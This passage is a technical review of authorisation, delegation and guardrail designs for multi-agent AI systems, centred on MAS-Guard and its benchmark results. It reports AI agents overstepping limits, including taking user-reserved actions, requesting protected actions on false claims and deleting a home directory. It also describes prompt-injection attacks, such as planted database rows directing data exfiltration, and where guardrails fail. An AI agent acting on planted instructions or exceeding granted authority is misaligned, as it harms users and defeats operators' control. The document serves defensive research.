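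*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which shows who sent a message, from authorisation, which determines whether the sender may take the action it requests. A message can also contain a claim, such as "the manager approved this payment", which may be false even if the right agent sent it over a secure channel.

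### Genuine messages that do harm

Neither problem requires an attacker. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in simulated company workflows. In one workflow, a requester asks a relay agent a question, and the relay passes it to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. The specialist could check what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did so in 90 runs. In 70 of those runs, restricted information reached a requester with no right to it. The relay did little to prevent this, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

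In the personnel version of this workflow, the models revealed performance ratings in 21 of the 30 runs but never revealed anyone's pay. They apparently withheld what looked sensitive, regardless of the requester's permissions.

Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to send the requester's verified permissions along with the delegated question. In 20 new runs with one model, nothing leaked and every request still got an answer. With so few runs, though, the true leak rate could be as high as 17%.

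False claims spread in a similar way. In a sales workflow, agents pass discount details from a meeting summary to a customer database and then to an email. In one run, a finance manager was inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. The summary omitted the lack of approval, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved. The email misstated the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs. Signatures would not have prevented these errors, because every agent in the chain was genuine.

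### Speaking, approving and acting

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate these questions by describing a multi-agent system as three structures:

- The communication structure lists which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorisation structure lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough.
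- The execution structure lists which agents can request each action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the approval before it acts.

An agent can have a role in passing messages, granting approval or carrying out actions without having a role in the other two. For example, a relay may deliver a signed message saying that a $100 expense claim is approved when nobody has approved it. Delivering the message does not entitle the relay to approve claims. The payment happens only if an agent requests it and the payment tool accepts the proof of approval.

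The tool uses code to check the proof. It accepts a proof if the signatures cover this exact claim and action, are recent enough, and come from a group that is allowed to approve the payment. Several signatures from the same signer count as one.

The authority cut measures how many signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. For an action x, it is the size of the smallest group that can approve x:

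κ(x) = min |Q|, where Q ranges over the groups that may approve x

Suppose that A, B and C are the possible approvers of the $100 claim.

| Policy | Who can approve | Authority cut | Attacker controls A | Attacker controls A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | A | 1 | Valid proof | Valid proof |
| Two of three | A and B, A and C, or B and C | 2 | No valid proof | Valid proof |

The number of agents that relayed the message doesn't affect the cut. Adding an exception can lower it, because the cut is the minimum over all the groups. For example, if the company also let its finance director approve claims alone, the cut under the second policy would fall to 1.

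The cut also depends on independent signers. Zhu and colleagues assume that signers do not share credentials and that honest signers never sign an unsupported false claim. People in different departments may come close to meeting these assumptions, but three agents that run on the same model and read the same planted document probably don't, since that document could persuade all three to sign without any stolen credential.

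Zhu and colleagues then compared what models request with what the tool does. They gave each of four models 240 trials in which the claim was false and the proof invalid.

| Model | Requested the protected action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the tool rejects every invalid proof. The request rates matter more, because if an operator had left the decision to Nemotron or Llama, the action would have gone ahead in more than half of the trials.

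Models are also poorly suited to doing this check themselves, because they can read a date or a name in a proof but cannot verify a signature. Of ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an out-of-date proof made at least three models send far fewer requests. The task can still continue after the tool refuses a request. Zhu and colleagues showed the model the true state after each of the 257 refusals, and it chose a safe next step every time.

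The tool cannot catch a false claim that comes with a valid proof. In a test with Llama, it acted on every false claim when the attacker controlled enough signers to produce a valid proof, and on none when the attacker controlled fewer. It also completed every legitimate action. To catch such claims, the tool would have to check the facts independently, for example in the company's ledger. Zhu and colleagues suggest this check but did not test it.

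The Llama result is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues also piloted Claude and Nemotron, but excluded both because they did not behave as the controls required, even though their answers had the right format. Excluding them favoured a model that acts readily, so the jump from 0% to 100% mainly confirms that the tool followed its rules.

An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. Under the two-of-three policy, Claude requested the false action in only 3.3% of trials, even when the attacker controlled two signers. But it acted on only 0.8% of true claims, so it would have stopped nearly all legitimate work.

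Telling a model who signed a message did not make it better at judging whether the content was true. In one test, signed delegation increased how often Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by about as much when it was true. In another, a verified identity changed little for Claude or Llama, while Nemotron stopped acting on both true and false claims.

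These tasks are all synthetic. Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the three structures together in one workflow, but relay agents produced messages in the wrong format and the experiment gave no usable results. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such failures happen in real companies. The case for a check at the tool does not depend on these rates, because the tool returns the same answer whichever model makes the request.

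### Checks on each message

An operator can put six checks on a message between agents. The table shows what each would do in the email workflow.

| Check | How it decides | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and audience | Code verifies the sender and the intended receiver | A fake database agent, or a request copied to a different receiver | A planted instruction that the real database agent repeats |
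| Permitted route | Code looks up the two agents in a list | A request sent straight from the database agent to the notification agent | The same request passed on by the orchestrator |
| Format | Code compares the message with a schema | A sentence in a reply that should contain only figures | False figures |
| Topic | A model compares the request with the receiver's role | A request that the notification agent look up salaries | A harmful email, since sending emails is its role |
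| Delegated authority | Code compares the action with the permissions passed down from the user | An email to an address the user did not name | A misleading summary sent to the right person |
| Receiver's own policy | Code applies the receiver's fixed limits | Any email outside the company, whoever asks for it | Harmful requests within those limits |

The receiving agent has to check that a message was meant for it, because an attacker could otherwise copy a valid request and replay it to another agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) also ties each credential to the agent that holds it, to prevent other agents from using it if it is stolen. In one test, a stolen credential still worked because the thief could also pose as the victim. The protection therefore depends on how reliably the system verifies the agents' identities.

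Developers often have to build these checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi looked at the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, and found no built-in limits on what one agent can delegate to another. The current authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol do not make authority narrow when one agent delegates to another either. (Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They ran their scenario only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.)

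*AgentCap* (2026) proposes a strict list of permitted routes. An agent may delegate to another only if a rule names both agent types, and each rule limits how deep the chain of delegations can go. In the email workflow, the operator would let the orchestrator delegate to the database agent and the notification agent, but would write no rule allowing those two to delegate to each other. Checking such a list takes little compute, but the list would not have stopped the attack by Naik and colleagues, because every message in that attack followed a permitted route.

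An operator can also restrict the order in which agents act. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a policy that forbids certain sequences of actions across a whole session. One test attack read data, wrote it elsewhere and then sent it in an internal message. The policy allowed any two of these actions together but not all three in sequence, so it blocked the last step. An attack that read the data in one session and sent it in another got through.

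Requiring replies to follow a fixed format can keep out much planted text. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the user asked which department a colleague worked in. If the database agent had been able to reply only with a department from a fixed list, it could not have included the social security numbers or the request to email them. This works for short answers but not for summaries, which need free text.

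Free text also changes as agents pass it on. Zhu and colleagues found no large difference in any of 27 comparisons when they changed a message's route but kept its final text the same. When relays could rewrite the message, 10 of 27 comparisons showed a large difference, although none of these recurred in three of the four models. An orchestrator should therefore forward an approval or a restriction word for word, even if it paraphrases the rest of the task.

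A topic check needs a model and a description of the receiver's job, such as the role contracts in MAS-Guard. It catches requests sent to the wrong agent. It helps least when a harmful request fits the role.

The receiver also needs limits that do not depend on the sender, which an attacker may have compromised. The notification agent could have a limit of one email per task and a list of permitted domains. Code outside the agent should enforce both limits, because an attacker may persuade the agent's own model. In the follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues, a narrowly limited tool was enough to stop the attack through a peer.

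### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised. If the sub-agent had been given access only to the project directory, the same command would have failed.

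Surapani and colleagues find four conditions for safe delegation in recent proposals. A delegation should preserve the chain of who delegated to whom, narrow the authority at each hop, tie that authority to a task, and leave evidence for an audit.

One of their examples shows why all four matter. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent, whose valid credential lets it pay. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Each condition would help in a different way:

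- If the chain is preserved, the payment tool can see that the work began with a request for a summary.
- If authority narrows, the finance agent gets permission to read invoices but not to pay them.
- If the authority belongs to the task, it ends with the summary, even if the credential has hours left to run.
- If there is audit evidence, an investigator can find out which agent passed on the payment request.

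Surapani and colleagues describe these conditions as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The hardest step is turning an instruction such as "summarise and send the report" into a list of permitted actions, recipients and documents that code can check. A signed record can prove which key delegated the authority, but not that the user intended the result.

Muruaga gives the second condition an exact rule. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources R that it may use, the types of action A that it may take, the classes of data D that it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that are forbidden within a session. When agent i receives work from agent i − 1, software combines the delegator's scope with the scope of agent i's own role:

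S(i) = (R(i−1) ∩ R_role, A(i−1) ∩ A_role, D(i−1) ∩ D_role, X(i−1) ∪ X_role)

An agent keeps a permission only if both its delegator and its role have it, and it inherits every prohibition. The software that enforces these rules runs outside the agents, so no agent can give itself more permissions.

Suppose the notification agent in a version of the email workflow asks a third agent to look up the recipient's address in the staff directory. The user is allowed to use the statistics, the directory, the salary table and the mail tool, and to read data and send email inside or outside the company.

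| Agent | What its role allows | What it gets in this session |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Statistics, directory, mail tool. Read, send inside, send outside | The same |
| Notification agent | Directory, mail tool, calendar. Read, send inside, send outside | Directory, mail tool. Read, send inside, send outside |
| Directory agent | Directory, salary table. Read, update | Directory. Read |

The directory agent cannot use the salary table because the orchestrator had no access to pass on, even though the user is allowed to see the table and the agent's role includes it. The agent also cannot update the directory, because nobody above it in the delegation chain could.

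Agents also inherit prohibitions through this chain. Suppose the orchestrator's role forbids combining a data read with an email outside the company. The notification agent inherits this rule, and the software applies it across the whole session. Once the database agent has read the statistics, the notification agent cannot email anyone outside the company. If the user wants to send the statistics to an outside auditor, the session must include that exception from the start.

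Muruaga also limits totals, such as the number of irreversible actions. Each agent inherits the amount its delegator has already used, so an agent cannot renew its allowance by delegating. If the limit is three emails and the orchestrator has sent two, the notification agent can send one.

This accounting follows a single chain down from the user, so agents that work in parallel also need a shared total. In another workflow by Ma and colleagues, five service agents could pay compensation to the same customer. Each could stay within its own limit, but together they exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs.

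The receiver has to verify the whole chain of delegated authority, not just the last link. In *AgentCap*, each agent signs the authority it passes on. The verifier works back from the last agent to the first grant, checking at each hop that the signature is valid, that the authority narrowed, and that no one has since revoked it. It repeats these checks every time instead of relying on an earlier result.

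### How much does narrowing protect, and what does it cost?

Dantuluri and Sundi measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could take in 2,000 random scenarios. With a broad credential passed down unchanged, it could take all 8,100 actions in their simulated environment. With narrowed authority, it could take only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. The gap depends on the size of their environment, but a larger environment would not have increased the 1.5 average.

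Muruaga proves that no agent in a delegation chain can reach more than the agent before it, provided that the software applies the rule and counts what each agent has used. If every role is broad, however, the last agent can reach as much as the first. The software gave the expected result in all 99 scripted scenarios, each with two to eight delegations. Muruaga designed these tests, so they mainly confirm that the code follows the rules.

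Narrowing an agent's scope also doesn't prevent misuse within that scope. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on single agents, Muruaga's system stopped every attempt to steal data. But 60.4% of the attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. An operator has to check the arguments of the tool call to stop those attacks.

Xu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that narrowing can also be a hindrance. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserves some actions. In one, the agents must prepare a batch of supplier payments but may not issue any until the user approves. The tasks involve no attacker, and the tools for the reserved actions are available throughout.

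A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors above the working agents and 19.8% with three levels. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% but completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% under supervisors. The systems with more levels also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the increase. A strong lead agent with weaker agents below it took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when the strong model filled every role.

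Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first checks every pending call against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions for every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second uses a policy that can only become narrower as it passes down the chain of agents. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points.

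This result is a reason not to rely on narrowing alone. A likely explanation is that if one delegation leaves out a permission that a later step needs, no agent further down can restore it. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by passing the requester's permissions down intact, and all 20 of their requests got an answer.

Muruaga reports smaller losses of 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval and 13.9 points when the system refused them. But those figures come from AgentDojo, which tests single agents, so they are little help in estimating the losses from delegation.

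On this evidence, the best policy is to narrow only coarse permissions, such as which tools and tables an agent may use, as work passes from one agent to the next. These permissions should come from fixed roles. To judge whether a particular call fits the task, a checker should compare it with the application's record of the user's request.

### Agents that belong to someone else

The measures above work best when one operator runs all the agents. An outside company's notification agent may use its own credentials to pass the work to further agents that the operator cannot see, and the operator's narrowing rule does not apply to those agents.

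A signed statement that authority has narrowed is of limited use across companies. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents communicating over A2A may not share a vocabulary for permissions, so the receiver cannot verify the claim. One company's "reporting access" might include another company's "personnel data". It is also unsettled who may vouch for an agent's role, how quickly partners learn of a revoked permission, and who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm.

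The operator can still control what leaves the system. The orchestrator can send the outside agent a finished summary and one address, with no access to the database behind them. If the agent does need access, the operator can issue a credential that expires with the task and check each use at the data source. The orchestrator should treat the agent's reply as information, even if it is signed and phrased as a request.

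The operator should similarly give each outside partner's agent a local account with few permissions and use those permissions to decide each request. The permissions should not change if the agent claims in a message to be a "finance administrator" at its own company.

The choice of partner also needs a check, since an A2A agent card is the agent's own description of what it can do. In one of Ma and colleagues' workflows, agents chose a contract reviewer based on such claims, and in 149 of 240 runs they passed over the reviewer with access to the policy documents the job required. Those agents all worked for the same simulated company and had no reason to lie. With outside agents, the operator should keep a list of approved partners, record their keys and test their abilities before the orchestrator can send them work.

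## How do separate policies work together in one system, and how well do they protect it?

When users, tools and agents each have their own checks, several checks may judge the same message and disagree. MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues built at Oracle AI, is a good system to study because it has checks for all three. They also measured how much protection remained when they switched parts of it off.

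### Local checks and system checks

MAS-Guard has a local layer and a system layer. Local checks run inside an agent's loop, when it receives a user's message, calls a tool or reads a result. System checks run in the software that carries messages between agents, so they also cover agents whose internal steps are hidden.

The type of event determines which local check runs.

| Event | What the check asks | If the answer is bad |
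|---|---|---|
| User message | Does it try to override the agent's instructions? | Block |
| Tool result | Does it contain live instructions to the agent? | Block |
| Tool call, unless the tool is marked read-only | Does the action advance the user's task? | Confirm |

All three checks use Gemma-4-26B, regardless of which model runs the agents, and allow an event when the verdict is uncertain. Exempting read-only tools saves model calls, but it leaves the database agent's queries without a local check. MAS-Guard also omits the pending call's arguments from the tool-call check's input, so the check can confirm that the user asked for an email but not that the email is going to the right address.

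At the system layer, each agent has a role contract that Kachuee and colleagues call an Agent Charter. It describes the agent's job, the formats it may accept and send, the kinds of content it may not handle (such as passwords), the topics it may discuss, and its capabilities, such as internet access. MAS-Guard compares each message with the sender's rules for outgoing messages and the receiver's rules for incoming ones. Code checks formats and capabilities, and a model judges topics. An attacker who rewrites an agent's instructions doesn't change its contract, because the contract belongs to the system's owner.

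MAS-Guard applies route rules before it checks the contracts. It looks for the sender and receiver in a list of blocked routes, then in a list of allowed routes. If the pair is on neither list, the default rule can block the message, return it with feedback or let it pass. A message on a permitted route must still pass the contract checks. MAS-Guard won't start if the same route is on both lists, so the blocked list matters most when the default is to let unlisted pairs through.

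### When checks disagree

When policies produce different verdicts, MAS-Guard applies the strictest, in the order block, confirm, reflect, allow. It doesn't take a vote or use another model to decide. Each check reports only whether it found a violation, and the developer chooses in advance which action follows.

Majority voting would be a poor way to combine checks that look for different things. If the notification agent is about to email the wrong person, the checks for injected text and message format may both pass and outvote the recipient check, which is the only one with the relevant evidence. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) rejects majority voting for a similar reason. When several tools work in a chain, its method applies the most restrictive level that any of them declares for each security control, so permissive tools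 can't weaken a strict tool's requirements.

Under this rule, one mistaken check can stop a legitimate message, and no other check can correct it. In one harmless AgentLeak task, MAS-Guard's semantic check blocked an agent's document request as excessive, even though the request used only permitted fields. Developers should therefore reserve "block" for checks they trust and give doubtful ones a milder action. MAS-Guard does this for tool calls by requesting confirmation when a check flags a possible mismatch.

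Taking only the strictest verdict can also discard useful requirements. For example, one check may require a manager's approval for an email while another requires the sender to remove a name from it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes applying the strictest verdict but keeping the requirements from every check, so both must be met before the email is sent.

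Some rules can't be satisfied together. If the database agent may send only structured data and the orchestrator accepts only plain text, MAS-Guard will block every reply. The method for tool chains checks rules for compatibility and rejects unsatisfiable combinations before any work starts, which is better than discovering them through failed tasks.

### A policy for the email workflow

The following policy applies MAS-Guard's design to the email workflow, with one addition at the end. The wording is simplified, and each double arrow stands for two routes.

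```
Routes
  allow   user <-> orchestrator
          orchestrator <-> database agent
          orchestrator <-> notification agent
          database agent <-> query tool
          notification agent <-> mail tool
  block   everything else

Contracts (block on violation)
  orchestrator
    job            divide up the user's request, combine the results
    must not send  work that the user did not request
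  database agent
    job            answer requests for departmental statistics
    must not send  queries for individual records, individual records,
                   or requests for other agents to act
  notification agent
    job            email the summary that the user asked for
    must not take  a recipient the user did not name,
                   or data the summary does not need

Local checks
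  user message     tries to override instructions       -> block
  tool result      contains instructions to the agent   -> block
  tool call        does not advance the user's task     -> confirm
                   (skip tools marked read-only)

Exact match
  mail tool        recipient differs from the address
                   recorded in step 1                   -> block
```

The orchestrator may ask other agents to act, but the database agent may not. The added exact match works like the grants that Racioppi proposes. In Kachuee and colleagues' sample contract for a notification agent, the rule about recipients is instead a sentence for a model to interpret.

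### A clean run and an attack

In a clean run, the user's message passes the local injection check, and the orchestrator's requests fit the contracts of the agents that receive them. The database agent's query skips the local check because the query tool is read-only, but it must still fit the agent's contract. The rows contain no instructions, and the reply contains only figures. In step 7, the email goes out because sending it advances the task and the address matches the record. The local checks also scan the mail tool's receipt before the notification agent reads it.

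Kachuee and colleagues report a real run much like this one. A user asked the system to email the internal audit team the departments of the five employees with the highest ID numbers. MAS-Guard allowed every message because the query used a public table, and the email contained only what the user had requested and went to the recipient she had named.

Suppose a database row contains an instruction to email individual records to an outside address. The table shows which rules apply at each point if nothing has stopped the attack earlier.

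| Point in the run | What the attack does | Rule that applies | Verdict if the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | The query result delivers the instruction | Local check on tool results | Block |
| Second query | The database agent asks for individual records | Database agent's contract | Block |
| Step 5 | The database agent returns the records and asks for an email | Database agent's contract | Block |
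| Step 6 | The orchestrator passes on the records and the address | Notification agent's contract | Block |
| Step 7 | The notification agent calls the mail tool | Local check on tool calls | Allow, since the user did ask for an email |
| Step 7 | The call contains the outside address | Exact match | Block |

At step 7, one check allows the call and another blocks it, so MAS-Guard's rule for combining verdicts stops the email. The route rules never help, as in the attack by Naik and colleagues.

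The attack has to get past five rules, but four of them depend on a model's judgement, and wording that fools a model once may fool it again. The exact match doesn't have this weakness, but it protects only the address. If the planted text instead got the agents to add private records to the email to the right recipient, only the other four rules could stop it.

A block at step 4 also leaves the database agent without its figures. The run continues with whatever fallback the application has, and the user may hear only that the statistics were unavailable. Sometimes the agents recover from a block. In one test, a hijacked coding agent put a real person's name in a copyright notice at the top of its code. MAS-Guard blocked the messages containing the name until a clean version arrived, and the task succeeded.

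### How much protection did MAS-Guard give?

Kachuee and colleagues ran MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with a total of 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks. These are the attack success rates for GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Benchmark | Attacks | What the attacker wants | No guardrail | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (several agents) | 1,000 | To hijack or disrupt a team of agents, or extract information from it | 24.0% | 11.0% |
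| AgentLeak (several agents) | 666 | To make agents leak private fields | 23.1% | 5.0% |
| OmniLeak (several agents) | 1,000 | To steal data through the email workflow | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS (several agents) | 355 | To make agents misuse tools, for example by impersonation | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| ASB (one agent) | 1,270 | To make the agent run a malicious tool | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| OverThink (one agent) | 2,324 | To make the agent waste effort on a decoy problem | 34.5% | 0.0% |
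| All six | 6,615 | | 27.1% | 4.8% |

The overall rates weight each benchmark by its number of attacks, so OverThink, which measures wasted computation, supplies 35% of the attacks counted. The result doesn't depend much on OverThink, because the rate still falls from 22.3% to 5.3% when all six benchmarks count equally.

Results for the other two agent models were similar overall:

| Agent model | Attack success, no guardrail | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, no guardrail | Utility, MAS-Guard |
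|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard reduced utility by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Each utility figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the true reduction could be zero or a few points.

The same policies protected some models much better than others. With MAS-Guard on, 26.6% of ACIArena attacks still succeeded against Grok-4.3, compared with 7.9% against Muse-Glimmer-30B. Grok-4.3 was also the only model on which the email workflow provided a real test, with the average severity of exposure falling from 16.3% to 0.1%. The other two models leaked almost nothing in that workflow even without a guardrail. (Naik and colleagues had not released their code at the time, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt the workflow and wrote new attacks.)

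### Is there a better defence?

Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. Two of these only add reminders or markers to untrusted text, and others use a model to filter answers or judge tool calls. MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate with all three agent models. Most of the other defences either stopped few attacks or badly disrupted ordinary work. With GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, LlamaFirewall kept utility at 48.5% but left attack success at 22.1%, while AgentDoG cut attack success to 13.0% but cut utility to 25.5%.

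FIDES, the planner that tracks where data came from, ranks below MAS-Guard overall but did better against attacks on multi-agent systems. The table combines the results of the four multi-agent benchmarks, weighted by number of runs.

| Agent model | Attack success, FIDES | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, FIDES | Utility, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.4% | 5.0% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
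| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.2% | 4.1% | 48.4% | 45.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 4.0% | 13.6% | 44.4% | 53.3% |

FIDES no longer led on the single-agent benchmarks. Between 37% and 72% of the ASB attacks succeeded against it, depending on the agent model, compared with 12% to 14% against MAS-Guard. ASB includes attacks in the user's own message, and FIDES's method of tracking untrusted data is poorly suited to stopping those. In the quantum-computing case, for example, the agent ran the identity-theft tool despite FIDES. Agents using FIDES also answered only about half of the harmless OverThink questions correctly, because answering them requires reading search results.

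This suggests using different defences on different surfaces, such as a classifier for user messages and data tracking for what tools and other agents return. Kachuee and colleagues did not test that combination, and it might well struggle, as FIDES does, with tasks that depend on a document's contents.

### Which checks did the work?

Kachuee and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-Terra with parts of MAS-Guard switched off. The last column below gives their overall attack success rates, and the other two columns split them by benchmark type, again weighted by the number of attacks.

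| Checks switched on | Several agents | One agent | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 38.1% | 27.1% |
| Deterministic system checks | 13.3% | 37.4% | 26.4% |
| Semantic system checks | 5.5% | 35.3% | 21.7% |
| Local checks | 10.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Local and semantic system checks | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| All | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

Local checks accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks where there was one agent, while semantic system checks accounted for most of it where there were several. Local checks alone cut the overall attack success rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, but this overstates how well they protect multi-agent systems, because over half of the attacks targeted a single agent. In a system with several agents, local checks alone stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

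In one OverThink attack, a retrieved document told the agent to solve an unrelated mathematical exercise and put the result in its answer. The local check blocked the document because it contained instructions. In an AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a reviewer a draft letter that included a social security number and asked the reviewer to remember it. The local checks let the message through because it did not look like an injection. The problem was who would receive the number, and the semantic system check blocked the message because the contract did not allow that disclosure.

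This is good evidence that the surfaces need different checks, but it doesn't show whether they need different policies, because an operator could run both kinds of check on every message with the same settings.

### Why did the deterministic checks add so little?

MAS-Guard's deterministic checks alone lowered the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. That seems inconsistent with the strong results for authorisation gates, which also apply fixed rules in code. In Muruaga's AgentDojo tests, for example, such a gate cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero.

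This is mostly because the two kinds of code check different things. MAS-Guard's route rule checks whether the notification agent may use the mail tool at all. In an attack on the email workflow, the agent has that permission, so the rule allows the action. An authorisation gate can block it by checking whether this agent may send these data to this address for this task. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorise each action separately instead of granting broad trust in advance. Routes, formats and general capabilities are all permissions granted in advance, and most attacks in these benchmarks stay within them.

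The results also depend on how researchers test the gates. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a monitor that refuses any action on a resource that nobody had delegated to the agent. The monitor was certain to stop every violation in the test, because the test counted as violations exactly the actions that the monitor refuses. In Muruaga's test, software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. This is a sensible way to test a gate without depending on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how often real attacks stay within an agent's permissions.

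In the test from *Permitted but Unauthorized*, a smaller model with access to the same list of delegated resources as the monitor also stopped every violation. A semantic check can therefore sometimes work as well as code if it has the right information, although 40 runs per condition are too few to rule out occasional mistakes.

Kachuee and colleagues also gave the deterministic checks little to enforce. They installed no contract checks for OverThink, switched off the capability check for ASB, and let messages on unlisted routes pass for ACIArena. The 26.4% figure is therefore partly a result of limited configuration. But even where the configuration was fuller, the checks reduced attack success only slightly, from 23.1% to 22.8% on AgentLeak and from 7.6% to 7.3% on TAMAS.

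Route and format rules are still worth having because they use little compute and occasionally catch something. In one ACIArena case, code blocked a message containing a web address that the sender's contract prohibited. But these rules are not a substitute for an authorisation gate. In the email policy, the exact match on the recipient provides some of that authorisation.

### Reasons to expect less protection in practice

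MAS-Guard's developers ran the only tests described here. They withheld the exact prompts for the local checks because attackers could use them to find weaknesses. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the results hard for others to reproduce.

More importantly, the policies drew on advance knowledge of the kinds of attack in each benchmark. Kachuee and colleagues had a coding agent, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, write the contracts and route rules from each benchmark's documentation and a set of sample cases. The samples were separate from the test cases, and the policies stayed fixed once testing began. But the ACIArena contracts prohibit disclosure of the invented identity and credentials that the benchmark's attackers try to extract. For AgentLeak, software filled in each contract with the fields and values that the scenario forbids, a list that an operator seldom has.

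The local checks had less of an advantage because Kachuee and colleagues tuned their prompts on 2,200 samples from five other benchmarks. The single-agent results therefore probably predict performance on new attacks better than the AgentLeak results do.

MAS-Guard assumes that an attacker can take over agents but not the software that carries messages between them. If an attacker controls or bypasses that software, the system checks never run. The test attacks came from fixed benchmarks, so none were revised in response to MAS-Guard's refusals.

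There was also no user to answer confirmation requests, so MAS-Guard withheld every tool call that needed approval, including legitimate calls flagged by mistake. A real user might have raised utility by approving legitimate calls, or raised attack success by carelessly approving malicious ones.

### The missing comparison

None of these results compares a single policy with separate policies that use the same checks. Switching off a layer shows what it contributes, but not whether it should behave differently on each surface. Some related evidence favors separate policies, and some favors a single policy.

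In tests by Pham and colleagues, guardrail models trained for one task did very well on that task and badly on others. PolicyGuard-4B had an F1 score of 87.6 on policy violations but 7.1 on records of agents' actions. UniGuard, their small model trained on many formats, scored 64.8 and 66.4 respectively. Specialists would work better for an operator who can reliably send each kind of traffic to the right one, but sending traffic to the wrong one could be worse than using a generalist for everything.

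*SafePyramid* (2026) indirectly supports splitting policies. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judged cases against one rule at a time instead of a whole policy, its average score rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. The largest general-purpose models had much less trouble with whole policies, so this advantage may shrink as guardrail models improve. *QuadSentinel* (2025) reports higher accuracy and fewer false positives than guardrails that rely on a single model, but doesn't compare results by surface.

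*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has the design closest to the missing experiment. It gives the same coding agents one fixed set of permissions, then a set for each task, then separate permissions for each agent. The same malicious request appears in five places, including a README file, a source comment and test output. This design separates the effect of the permissions from the effect of where the attack arrives. The experiment varies the agents' permissions but doesn't vary how guardrails check their messages.

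A direct comparison could borrow this design and give the same agents, tasks and attacks three policies:

| Policy | Checks on each message | Thresholds | What an improvement over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All of them | One for each check | |
| Uniform, with tuned thresholds | All of them | One for each check on each surface | Surfaces need different thresholds |
| Separate | Only those chosen for the surface | One for each check on each surface | Surfaces need different checks |

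The researchers should test each policy twice, once giving its checks only the message and once also giving them the user's original request. Otherwise, separate policies might score better only because their checks had more information. The researchers would also have to set the thresholds so that all three policies block the same share of harmless tasks, because a policy could otherwise score better by blocking more tasks overall.

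Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so runs that compare policies should share a history for as long as possible. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) shows one way to do this. When a guardrail needed extra information in a tool call, the software returned to the moment before the agent chose the call and asked again with the longer form. Researchers could save each run just before the message under test and continue it under each policy. They would have to let every run finish, because a block often reduces utility later, when an agent fails to recover.

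People who haven't seen the attacks should write the policies, and some attackers should be free to adapt to refusals. Attacks should enter through all three surfaces, with results reported for each. To distinguish a 5% attack success rate from a 7% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2,200 attacks per policy on each surface, or 6,600 in all. Kachuee and colleagues used almost exactly that many in each setting. Their main comparison covered ten settings on three agent models and cost an estimated $14,000, so a test of this size is affordable.

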